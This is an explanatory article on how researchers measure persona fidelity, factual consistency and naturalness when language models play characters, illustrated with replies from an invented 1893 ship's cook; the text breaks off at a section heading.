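# Persona consistency and naturalness in language-model role-play: how they are measured and why models drift toward generic replies

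## What a model is asked to do when it plays a character

In language-model role-play, a person gives the model a description of a character, and the model writes that character's side of a conversation. The character may be a wizard from a novel, a patient for medical students to question, or an angry customer for a company to test its support software on. Researchers call the assigned character a persona. Most models used for role-play were first trained as assistants, and their characters tend to drift toward the assistant's polite, rather formal manner, which is much the same whoever is supposed to be speaking. This drift is hard to measure, and researchers have proposed several causes for it.

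Tom, an invented character, is a ship's cook in 1893 who cannot read, distrusts doctors and speaks curtly. Someone asks him what to do for a fever. A model playing Tom can get him wrong in several different ways, and knowing how a model comes to speak as anyone helps explain why.

### From predicting text to speaking as someone

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and the training procedure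 adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model.

A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow "What should I do for a fever?" with three more questions, as if the line came from a quiz, rather than answer it. It can still play a character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes putting a short preamble before the user's words, as in the script of a play, with a note on who is talking and some sample lines. The most plausible continuation is then whatever someone who fits the description would say. The model produces the character's reply by the same process it uses to continue an encyclopedia article.

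Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as a mixture of speakers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

In this formula, *c* is the conversation so far, *u* is the next utterance, and *z* is the speaker, including the speaker's mood, beliefs and aims. The formula amounts to picking a speaker who is plausible given the text so far, then picking something that speaker would say. Without a description, many speakers are plausible. A line about an illiterate cook in 1893 narrows the range, but more than one speaker still fits. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of twenty questions. A model told to think of an object doesn't choose one. It only gives answers that agree with its earlier answers, so if the player regenerates the final reveal, the object may be different. Similarly,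 the model hasn't chosen a name for Tom's ship until somebody asks for it.

Companies turn base models into assistants through post-training, which usually has two parts. The first, instruction tuning, continues next-token training on example requests paired with good answers. InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, learned from roughly 13,000 human-written examples, and Barolo notes that current systems often use millions, some of them synthetic. In the second part, preference training, people rank several answers to the same request, and training makes the higher-ranked kind of answer more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to predict the rankings and uses its scores to train the first. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly, without that second model.

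Developers typically introduce the assistant identity only after the text-prediction phase, according to Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. That identity draws mainly on helpful human characters the base model could already imitate, according to *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Kang and colleagues argue that post-training aims at a single consistent voice. In terms of their formula, the speaker's personality largely stops depending on the conversation. Taken literally, that is too strong, because assistant models do change their voice when a prompt gives them a role. Role-play evaluations should measure how much it changes.

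### The system prompt

An application's developer usually puts the persona in the system prompt, text that comes before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. For Tom it might read: "You are Tom, a ship's cook. The year is 1893. You never learned to read. You do not trust doctors. You speak curtly."

Persona prompts vary a good deal in how much detail they give. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide to the Claude models, says that even a single sentence about the role affects behaviour and tone. An older Anthropic page, *Keep Claude in character*, recommended including details of the character's personality and background, such as quirks. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), gives a typical short prompt, "You are now a British nobleman; please answer the following questions elegantly", and warns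 that such prompts may not keep the character stable. Personas are usually described in plain language. Of the 47 papers that *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviews, 44 took this approach, and the other three used methods such as extra training.

At each turn, the model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and the newest message as one sequence, and writes what comes next. The description of the character, Tom, takes up a few dozen words of that sequence, which may grow to thousands. Training has also made some continuations likely before the model reads anything about Tom.

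### What different uses need

Many people use role-play for entertainment. Wang and colleagues cite a May 2025 report that Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, had over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. They also list game characters, tutors and companions. A character made for entertainment has to stay recognisable over time because people come back to it. Whether the facts matter depends on the user. A fan will notice if a famous detective forgets the plot of his own novel, but a character that a user made up last week has only a paragraph of history.

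Training simulations have stricter requirements. Medical schools hire actors to play patients, and the systematic review *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* presents language models as a cheaper substitute that schools can scale up. A simulated patient must stay true to a medical case and also withhold some information. Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, name oversharing as one of the most common faults of simulated patients. They give each hidden fact in the patient's profile a condition for disclosing it and a trust threshold, and the model that writes the replies receives the fact only once the conversation has met both. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive.

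How a character speaks matters too. For *DischargeBench* (2026), two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and rated, among other things, whether each patient's language fitted its assigned education and health literacy. If a patient with little schooling describes symptoms in textbook prose, a student gets no practice at the difficult task of communicating with someone who doesn't know medical terms.

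Simulated users stand in for customers when a company or laboratory wants to test a support agent, which is often a language model too, without recruiting people. They need to be as awkward as real customers, but they aren't. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), GPT-4o playing a customer was polite in 49.0% of its turns, against 15.3% for real people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, against 29.0%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also reports more politeness from simulated users, with words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns and 19.9% of human ones, but similar numbers of words per turn.

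The first of these papers calls the result an "easy mode" for the agents under test, whose scores will be too high. Telling the model to be ruder would not be enough. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that the problem is in matching individual customers, because when a real customer becomes less willing to buy, the simulated version of that customer doesn't show it.

When a model simulates survey respondents, any single reply matters less than whether the answers of a thousand simulated people are distributed like those of a thousand real people. In one condition of *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the persona is four lines giving sex, age, education and income. In another, a model first expands those lines into a life story of 120 to 150 words. Kang and colleagues observe that a simulator's utterances can look reasonable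 one at a time but be too similar to one another to represent a population well.

A game studio and a medical school could therefore both want a model to play Tom, the cook, but with different requirements. The studio needs players to remember him, while the school needs him not to mention that he cannot read until a student hands him a leaflet.

### Four answers about a fever

Here are four replies that a model might give in Tom's name.

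Reply A:

> I'm sorry to hear that you're not feeling well. Here are some steps that may help:
>
> - Drink plenty of fluids.
> - Get as much rest as possible.
> - Keep the room cool and wear light clothing.
>
> If the fever persists, please consult a healthcare professional.

Reply B:

> Arrr, shiver me timbers! I read in the Liverpool paper that quinine be the thing for a fever, matey, so swallow it down with a tot o' rum and ye'll be dancin' a hornpipe by the mornin' watch!

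Reply C:

> Lie down. Drink the broth I bring you. And keep that doctor off you.

Reply D:

> I am Tom, a ship's cook in 1893. I cannot read, I distrust doctors and I speak curtly. For a fever, rest and drink water.

Reply A is close to the model's default behaviour, meaning how it replies when nobody has assigned it a persona. Its last line reflects a preference documented in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a first draft of guidelines for how models should behave from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The ideal response runs through possible causes and ends by suggesting a doctor, while the non-ideal response is a flat four-word diagnosis. The preference is sensible for an assistant, which should not diagnose strangers on one sentence of evidence, but the rejected answer is much closer to how Tom talks.

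OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points" and lets developers steer tone and format, so these habits are not meant to bind a character. By OpenAI's own standard, reply A fails under Tom's system prompt, at least in its tone and bullet points.

Reply A is also generic, meaning that it is close to the model's default behaviour and would be much the same whichever character the prompt had assigned. It could stand unchanged if Tom were a duchess or a bus driver. Politeness alone does not make a reply generic, since some characters, such as a butler, ought to be courteous.

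Persona fidelity is how well a reply fits the character's knowledge, voice, personality and behaviour. Reply A fits Tom very poorly because it is gracious where he is curt and sends the sick man to the people Tom distrusts. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates fidelity from the recall of facts about a character, because a reply can get every fact right and still be out of character.

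A reply is factually consistent if it does not contradict the persona description, earlier replies, or what the character could know. Reply B fails because it has Tom, who cannot read, reading the Liverpool paper, though a listener who enjoys the accent may miss the error. Nothing in Reply A conflicts with the year, the ship or Tom's schooling. Its recommendation of a professional is better counted as a lapse in fidelity than as a contradiction, since a man may distrust doctors and still send for one, but the border between the two is not always sharp. Because the description never names Tom's ship, the model can call it the *Margaret* in one conversation and the *Dunmore* in another, but changing the name within a single conversation is a contradiction.

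Naturalness is how closely a reply resembles what a person would say in that situation. Reply D is consistent with every line of the description, but nobody asked about a fever would answer that way. It also loses fidelity because it describes the speaker as curt instead of answering curtly. Reply B is unnatural because its sailor talks like a character in a play. Reply A would sound natural on a clinic's website but not in a ship's galley.

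Playing a character includes keeping replies to a length that suits the role. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts in which people playing patients averaged 12.9 words a turn. In the same role, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 41.3, but GPT-4o averaged only 11.8.

A model can sound like a person without sounding like the particular character it was asked to play. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) had 50 psychology students label short medical dialogues as human or computer-generated, and the students correctly identified only 42% of the computer-generated ones. The virtual patients often passed as human, but this result doesn't show whether they sounded like the specific patients in their scripts.

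Reply C does well on all three qualities, although a judge can't tell much from fourteen words. It is also worse medical advice than reply A, but that doesn't affect its rating on any of them.

Some questionnaires for simulated patients already measure these qualities separately. The one in *VeriSim* (2026) has yes-or-no items for invented symptoms and impossible claims, and five-point items for realism. The names for the qualities vary between questionnaires. The form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) uses "source-case fidelity" to cover clinical facts, severity and time course, which is mostly factual consistency in the sense used here.

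### Generic at once, or after a while

A model may give reply A to the first question, or it may open with reply C and then, forty messages later, answer a question about a burnt hand in the style of reply A. The second case is persona drift, movement away from the assigned character during a conversation. One question is enough to expose a character that is generic from the start, but detecting drift takes a long conversation and a comparison of later replies with the model's early ones. A model that starts with reply A will do well in that comparison because its early replies are already generic.

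The causes of generic replies may also differ between the first turn and later ones. At the first turn, the model has only the description and the question, so a generic reply suggests that training made such replies likely or that the description is too thin. Later, the conversation itself may also be a cause. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the conversation extends or overwrites the brief opening description as it continues, and that the role changes with it. They inferred this from how base models predict text and did not test it experimentally.

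Developers have long treated the problem as routine. Anthropic used to advise them to begin the model's replies with the character's name in brackets, especially in long conversations, to remind the model of its role. Its newer models no longer accept replies that the developer has begun, and the current guide puts such reminders in the user's turn.

Models sometimes break character abruptly. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues, in the study with the psychology students, cite earlier work in which simulated patients reverted to the assistant role, especially when a student failed to give clear clinical cues. As a precaution, they marked missing details such as a name or an occupation as unknown and told the model to make up a fitting answer. Abrupt breaks can happen at any point in a conversation, so a plot of scores averaged over many conversations would make them look like slow drift.

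## Persona fidelity: whether a reply fits the character

Researchers usually score persona fidelity in parts, because a reply can fit a character in one respect but not another. For example, if Tom grumbles in short, plain sentences but sends a sick shipmate to a doctor he himself distrusts, the reply matches his way of speaking but not his values.

| Part | What it means for Tom | How researchers score it |
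|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | He thinks of broth before medicine | Questions about the character's life and trade |
| Voice | Short, plain sentences | A rating of style against the description |
| Personality and values | Distrust of doctors | Interview answers against a reference profile |
| Emotion | Annoyance when a doctor comes near | Emotion labels against an original script |
| Behaviour | He keeps the doctor away | Choices against what the description calls for |

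In persona fidelity, knowledge means what the character draws on when speaking. Contradictions and facts the character could not know fall under factual consistency. The 2024 survey *From Persona to Personalization* also separates fidelity from abilities a model has regardless of which character it plays, such as fluency.

### Rubrics and targeted questions

In the simplest method, a person or a model judge marks a reply on each dimension of a rubric. *CHARACTERBENCH* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 22,859 replies, all scored by human annotators, from models playing 3,956 characters. The characters range from heroes of novels and historical figures to colleagues and therapists. Two of the 11 dimensions cover the persona itself: attributes, such as identity and opinions, and behaviour, including manner of speaking. The other nine cover memory and knowledge (three), emotion (two),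 morality (two), and how human and engaging the reply is (two).

An ordinary reply shows little of a character. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user remarks, "You must have sacrificed a lot", and the character answers that it was all worth it. The answer reveals one opinion but nothing about the character's memory or knowledge, so anyone scoring it for memory would be guessing. Zhou and colleagues therefore call a dimension dense if every reply shows it, as with morality, human-likeness and engagement, and sparse if it shows only when the user asks the right question.

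For the seven sparse dimensions, the researchers first pick a target, usually a fact from the profile or the conversation. They write a question that leads to the target, use it as the user's next message, and score the reply against the target. For a character whose profile places them in seventeenth-century England, the question might be whether they are familiar with computers. For Tom, it might be what the label on a medicine bottle says. The target also helps the scorer. When the researchers left it out of the judge model they had trained, the judge's correlation with human scores for emotional self-regulation in English fell from 0.65 to 0.32.

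The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are old, but the averages also hide how uneven they were. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, and its English scores were 4.12 out of 5 on persona, 3.39 on emotion and 4.79 on morality. In one of the two morality dimensions, the model plays an immoral character and scores higher if it stays moral. A company may well want that, but a villain who behaves well is out of character. The overall average therefore combines scores for staying in character with a score for breaking it.

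### Interviewing the character

Scoring a reply with a rubric requires a description of the character, and descriptions rarely cover a whole personality. Researchers try to draw one out by interviewing the character, often using the Big Five, a standard psychological model that describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

In early tests, the model filled in a personality questionnaire as the character. *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024) cites evidence that these ratings can conflict with the personality the model otherwise shows, and uses open questions instead. *PersonaArena* (2026) credits InCharacter (2024), the best-known interview method, with showing that imitating a character's language is not enough.

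An interview of this kind starts from the questionnaire. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, turn the item "I have a rich vocabulary", with its five degrees of agreement, into "Do you have a rich vocabulary?" The model answers as the character, in free text. A judge model then converts the answer back into a number, from 1 to 5 in the Big Five version of *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025). Averaging the numbers for each trait gives a profile, and the researcher compares it with a reference profile. One simple measure of error is

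$$E = \sum_{f} \lvert m_f - r_f \rvert$$

where *m* is the model's score on facet *f* of the personality and *r* is the reference score.

In one example from *CharacterGPT* (2024), scored on a 100-point scale, GPT-4's errors on the six facets of conscientiousness totaled 187 points. The paper's own method of building the persona reduced the total to 44. GPT-4's largest error was on deliberation, the habit of thinking before acting. The reference score was 13 and GPT-4's was 88, so the model had played a rash character as a careful one. The total doesn't show this because it leaves out the direction of each error.

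Someone also has to choose the reference profile. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses profiles from the Personality Database, a website where the public votes on the personalities of fictional characters and real people. The votes cover only the five broad traits, but the researchers needed six narrower facets, so they had to give intellectual curiosity and creative imagination the same value. A model that matches such a profile agrees with the people who voted, which is a reasonable aim for a famous character because the model has to live up to the audience's idea of that character. The profile can't settle a question on which the audience is split.

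Nobody has voted on Tom's personality, and his description doesn't specify whether he is imaginative. A full personality test would score him on that trait anyway. Zhou and colleagues left the Big Five out of their benchmark partly because such tests need a very well-rounded profile. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) examines whether a model can generate the personality profile instead of human annotators, as an aid to playing the character. Using a self-generated profile as a reference for scoring would be close to circular, because the same misreading of the character could shape both the profile and the performance. For an invented character, it is safer to score only what the description establishes.

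### Looking inside the reply

A single score for a whole reply can also hide faults that cancel each other out. Shin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write about its day as someone neither extroverted nor introverted. One version describes coffee, some work, a short walk and a few conversations. Another swings between delight at seeing friends and a wish to be alone. Both average out as neutral, but only the first fits the persona in the prompt.

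Their remedy is to split the reply into sentences and have GPT-4o score each one from 1 to 5 on the trait, leaving out sentences that show no personality. Accuracy is then the share of sentences that fall in the right third of the scale. By that measure the steady essay scores 1 and the swinging one 0. A second measure, internal consistency, is

$$IC = 1 - \frac{2\,\mathrm{SD}}{\max - \min}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the sentence scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, a reply whose sentences alternate between the two extremes scores 0, and one whose sentences all score the same gets 1, even if that score is wrong for the persona. A third measure compares the spread of sentence scores across repeated replies to the same prompt.

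GPT-4o did well when the persona was at the high end of a trait and badly when it was in the middle.

| Persona's level on the trait | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (for example, agreeable) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low (for example, disagreeable) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The interview column has the highest score in every row. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the interview questions naming the trait being tested, whereas in essays and posts the model has to express it unprompted. In the posts, a persona described as neither open- nor close-minded averaged 4.73 for openness, and an open-minded one averaged 4.71. The instruction to be neutral made no difference, which is how generic replies show up on this scale. The researchers suspect that preference training favours socially desirable traits.

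Scoring a reply sentence by sentence can misjudge a sentence whose meaning depends on its neighbours. "Lie down", for example, can be an order or a kindness depending on what follows. Sentence-level accuracy correlates at 0.91 with the older whole-reply version, so it probably changes the scores of particular replies more than the ranking of models.

Li and colleagues keep the reply whole and ask narrower questions about it. A judge model considers what the reply is trying to do, how the speaker stands toward the listener, and the style. For each of these it chooses among three labels: the reply fits the persona, is unclear, or goes against it. The score uses the probability that the judge gives to "fits", averaged over the three aspects:

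$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d} q_d(\text{fits})$$

Reply A would probably do acceptably on its purpose, helping a man with a fever, but badly on the other two.

To find out whether this works better than asking for one overall rating, Li and colleagues built three test sets for judges. The easy set pairs each reply with its own persona and with the opposite one, such as an agreeable reply with an agreeable and a disagreeable profile. The hard set instead uses a similar but wrong persona, such as an extroverted profile for an agreeable reply. The last set adapts multiple-choice questions from SocialBench, an older role-play test, and pairs each suitable reply with unsuitable ones. A judge passes an item only if it scores the right match above every wrong one.

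GPT-5.4, giving one overall rating, passed 97.0% of the easy items but at most 46.6% of the hard ones. Qwen2.5, a much older open model, passed 68.2% of the hard items with the three-part method. Much of that gap arises because ties count as failures, and two replies often get the same rating out of 5 but almost never the same probability. When a tie counts as half a success, GPT-5.4 scores 79.1% on the hard set and Qwen2.5 scores 80.9%. The three-part method still helps Qwen2.5, which scores 71.7% on that measure with a plain rating. The hard set is also debatable, because one person can be both agreeable and extroverted, and a reply written to show one trait may also suit the other.

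### Emotion and changes of mood

*EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's replies match a character's emotions, using scripts from the television comedy *Friends* in which people labelled the emotion of every line. The model reads the dialogue up to a character's next line, writes that line, and names its emotion from a list of seven. A similar emotion gets partial credit, so answering surprise instead of joy loses fewer points than answering sadness. The researchers also count how often each character moves from one emotion to another, such as from anger back to neutral, and compare those counts with the script.

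Telling the model which character to play lowered its emotional consistency. GPT-4o scored 0.484 with no information about the character, and 0.422 and 0.423 with two established role-play prompts. With GPT-3.5, one of those prompts brought the wording closer to the script (similarity rose from 0.208 to 0.230) but made the emotions match less well. Without prompts, the six characters differed from one another less than they do in the show, and with prompts they differed more. About 45% of the lines in one of the two datasets are neutral, and a model told that Chandler is sarcastic may give him too few neutral lines. The models are old, and each one labelled the emotion in its own lines, which may not be the emotion a reader would perceive.

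Mood also raises the question of whether a faithful character should change. Suppose a medical student spends ten minutes patiently asking Tom about his work, and Tom begins to answer in full sentences. A judge who checks his replies against the persona line "You speak curtly" will take off points. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, argue that this kind of scoring confuses a consistent identity with emotional rigidity. They separate long-term identity, which should stay the same, from momentary feelings and stress that builds up over a conversation, both of which should respond to events. The *Friends* scripts lend this some support. Chandler and Joey differ in how they move between emotions, especially negative ones, so a character's pattern of emotional change is part of their identity.

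Almost any inconsistency can be explained as a change of mood. If Tom becomes gracious and starts offering numbered steps, he may have come to trust the student, or the model may have slipped back into its default behaviour. A scorer can tell these apart only with rules written beforehand about what may change and what has to happen first. For example, the rules could allow Tom to talk more to someone who has earned his trust without allowing him to learn to read. The trust thresholds in the simulated psychiatric patients described earlier are such rules. Qi and colleagues report gains of 16% to 84% from a system that tracks these states and corrects lapses, but the evaluator that measured the gains is part of that system, so scores from an outside judge would be more convincing.

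### What characters say and what they do

An interview records how a character describes itself. Zhang, Tan and colleagues, in their study with the Personality Database, tested whether that description matches how the character behaves. Each simulated person filled in an 18-item questionnaire five times, then chose between actions in 30 everyday situations and answered 18 open questions about concrete behaviour. A fixed key scored the choices, and a model judge scored the open answers. For 75 well-documented characters and public figures, self-ratings correlated with the choices at 0.80 on average and with the open answers at 0.71.

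The same model produced all the answers, so some of this high agreement may reflect its habits rather than the persona. Agreement with the public's votes was lower, at 0.62 for the self-ratings, 0.57 for the choices and 0.52 for the open answers. When the model had only a sample of the person's dialogue, or a description drawn from it, the self-ratings correlated with the votes at only about 0.30. A model can therefore portray a coherent character that doesn't match the intended one. The choices in the situational questionnaire are also statements about what one would do, not observed behavior.

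*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's actions fit its persona. Its 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits. Each task gives the model a profile with hundreds of details and an everyday errand in which one or a few of those details should matter, without saying which. In one example, a model with a vegan's profile has to choose dinner. It may have to pick dishes in a questionnaire, chat with an assistant that keeps suggesting animal products, order on a restaurant website, or use a desktop ordering app. A program checks the model's choices, and a model judge reads the chats.

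The best of 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks, and the weakest passed 50.5%. The researchers then compared six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that existed in all four forms. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 80% of the scenarios in each form, but only 64.3% in all four forms. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 37.9% in all four. Luna passed 120 scenarios as a questionnaire but failed 37 of those in the app.

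Some of this is chance. When tasks were repeated with two other GPT-6 models, pairs of runs on the same task disagreed 8% to 26% of the time. Failures in the app can also come from clicking in the wrong place, but others clearly concern the persona. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 set up a new device for someone sceptical of social media, they worked through the screens without trouble but chose apps for photo sharing and public feeds.

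A model may pass a fidelity test without drawing on the persona, since many personas call for what it would have done anyway. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *ANIMASK*. Six models played the characters in 40 stories, and the researchers interviewed them in character along the way. At each of 3,846 decisions, the researchers also ran the same model without the persona, giving it only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge placed every action on a five-step scale, from backing down to crossing a line by force or deceit, and marked the one or two steps that the persona supported.

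Among characters who did well enough in their interviews, 80% to 86% of actions fell within the persona's range, depending on the model. About three-quarters already did without the persona. The action both fit the persona and differed in strength from what the model did without it in only 7% to 18% of decisions. One character, Isolde, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 for traits, but she backed down at a decision that called for force, as the model also did without her persona.

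Interview scores barely predicted how often the persona changed a decision, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the researchers had excluded characters with poor interviews, which left little variation to correlate, and because a persona that agrees with the model's default behaviour has few chances to change a decision. The comparison without a persona is still worth copying, since a fidelity score alone cannot distinguish a model playing a cautious character from one that is cautious by default.

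### Caricature

A model can also overdo a character. The table below shows scores for Tom's four replies from the previous section, with 0 to 2 points for each of knowledge, voice, values and behaviour. Emotion is left out because his description doesn't say how he feels about a shipmate's fever. The last column is a cruder score, which counts how many of six details from the description the reply mentions or shows: the sea, cooking, the year, illiteracy, distrust of doctors and curtness.

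| Reply | Knowledge | Voice | Values | Behaviour | Fit (of 8) | Details (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polite list | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B: stage pirate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C: broth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| D: recital | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Another scorer might give the pirate a point for voice, but any sensible scoring for fit would put reply C first. Counting details puts reply D ahead by six to three, since D recites the description. Reply C leaves out the year and Tom's schooling because a man with a fever has no use for them. A scorer who checks only whether each listed trait is present will make the same mistake of ranking D above C.

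Reply B exaggerates one fact about Tom, that he works on a ship, until nothing else about him is left. CoMPosT, a 2023 method that *Shachi* (2025) describes, measures both individuation and exaggeration. Individuation is whether a scorer can tell the simulated persona from the model's default one, and exaggeration is how far the simulation amplifies features associated with the persona and the topic. Reply A fails on individuation and reply B on exaggeration. How much exaggeration is acceptable depends on the use. *PersonaArena* notes that fictional characters often have more extreme traits than real people, so exaggeration that suits a cartoon sailor could make a simulated patient unrealistic.

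The two measures conflict. If someone asks Tom when supper is, he should say "Six." Almost anyone might give that answer, so a test that rewards only distance from the default will mark it as generic. Tuning a model to such a test will push Tom toward reply B.

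## Factual consistency: contradictions and knowledge the character should not have

A reply can sound like the character and still get the facts wrong. If someone asks Tom about his childhood and he growls, "Taught myself to read off flour sacks," the voice is right, but the line contradicts the persona description. If he says he has no children and later mentions a daughter, he contradicts an earlier reply, and the description doesn't settle which answer is correct. If he puts Liverpool on the Thames, he misstates a fact about the world he lives in. If he tells the man with the fever that antibiotics would clear it up, he may be right, but a cook in 1893 couldn't know that.

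A scorer needs different evidence for each of these failures. The scorer can catch the mistake about the flour sacks from the description and the one about the daughter from the conversation. Checking the statement about the Thames requires an outside source, and for the antibiotics the scorer must judge what a man in Tom's position could have learned.

A test also needs different kinds of questions. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026) asked simulated clients some questions that the client's description answers and others that it doesn't. They also repeated earlier questions, sometimes in new words. Repeating a question matters most when the description doesn't contain the answer, as with the name of Tom's ship.

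### Labelling pairs of sentences

The early automatic tests relied on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. For example, "I never learned to read" entails "I can't read", contradicts "I read it in the paper", and is neutral toward "I like broth".

Early work on factual consistency used PersonaChat, a 2018 collection of conversations between crowd workers who each played a person described in a few sentences. Models trained on it still contradicted their descriptions. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) partly attributes this to the training objective, which rewarded predicting the human's next line and had no term for consistency.

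Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, turned PersonaChat into about 310,000 labelled sentence pairs for training. Workers reduced each persona sentence to a short fact, such as "I, have pet, dog". Two sentences with the same fact counted as an entailment. Changing part of the fact, such as short to tall or three sisters to four, produced a contradiction. The labels are looser than strict logic would allow, so a remark about preparing for chess tournaments is labelled as entailing "I like to play chess", and "I'm a lawyer" is labelled as contradicting "I'm a doctor", although a few people are both.

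The best classifier trained on these pairs labelled 92% of a human-checked test set correctly. Welleck and colleagues then used it to rank contradictory replies lower among a dialogue model's candidates. In conversations about what a person has, such as pets or cars, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. Those dialogue models were far weaker than current ones. Two years later, *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) found that their successors were still highly insensitive to contradictory words.

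The method has a limit that better classifiers don't remove, which is that it compares only two sentences at a time.

### Scoring Tom

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (2019) turned the labels into a score. Each sentence of the description earns the reply +1 for an entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for a contradiction, and the score is the sum:

$$C(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{NLI}(u, p_j)$$

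Here *u* is the reply and the *p*'s are the *m* sentences of the description. Tom's description has five, and labelling his four replies by hand gives these totals:

| Sentence | A: polite list | B: stage pirate | C: broth | D: recital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's cook | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The year is 1893 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Never learned to read | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Does not trust doctors | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
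| Speaks curtly | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **−1** | **1** | **5** |

Some of these labels are debatable. A stricter scorer would take a point from reply A for recommending a professional, and a more generous one would give reply C a point for being curt as well as for disliking doctors. Reply D would still score highest by a wide margin.

Like the earlier count of details, the score rewards a reply for reciting the description, regardless of the question. A model tuned to this score would learn to talk like reply D, and *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning* (2021) found a trade-off between persona consistency and fluency.

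Adding up the labels also lets entailments offset contradictions. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) gives the example of a reply with three entailments and one contradiction, which scores 2 and beats a reply with one entailment and no contradictions. In Tom's case, a recital that got his reading wrong would score 3, two points more than reply C. To address this, the paper reports a separate contradiction ratio.

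### Relevant and irrelevant facts

Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, start from the observation that a question makes only some facts relevant. A relevant fact is an active constraint, and the reply should express it. An irrelevant fact is a passive constraint, and the reply only has to avoid contradicting it. Their active-passive constraint score adds up the probability that the reply satisfies each constraint:

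$$V = \sum_i \big[\, g_i e_i + (1 - g_i)(1 - c_i) \,\big]$$

For each fact *i*, *g* is the probability that it is relevant to the question, *e* the probability that it supports the reply, and *c* the probability that the reply contradicts it. Since most facts are irrelevant to most questions, even an empty reply collects many points. Peng and Shang therefore subtract what a reply neutral toward every fact would earn, which leaves

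$$\Delta V = \sum_i \big[\, g_i e_i - (1 - g_i)\, c_i \,\big]$$

Suppose that only Tom's distrust of doctors is relevant to the fever. Reply A then scores 0, reply B scores −1, and replies C and D both score 1. Reply D, the recital, loses its four-point lead because it no longer gains points for mentioning the year or Tom's schooling, though there is no penalty for mentioning irrelevant facts. If the scorer gives Tom's being a cook a 50% chance of being relevant, D scores 1.5 and leads again.

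The formula also gives zero both for contradicting a fact and for ignoring it when the fact is certainly relevant. If Tom called the ship's doctor the finest man aboard, he would score the same on that fact as if he had not mentioned doctors.

To test the score, the researchers invented three characters that no model could have seen in training, with 8, 19 and 30 facts. People who had memorised the facts marked the replies out of ten, and their marks put the methods of building a character in a similar order to the score. For Eve, a spy with 30 facts, the score was 4.8 when the model was given the five most relevant facts for each question, and 3.9 when the whole description was in the prompt. The human marks were 5.8 and 5.0. The raters judged faithfulness to a list of facts, so their agreement with the score doesn't show that they would have preferred reply C to reply D.

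### Interrogating a persona

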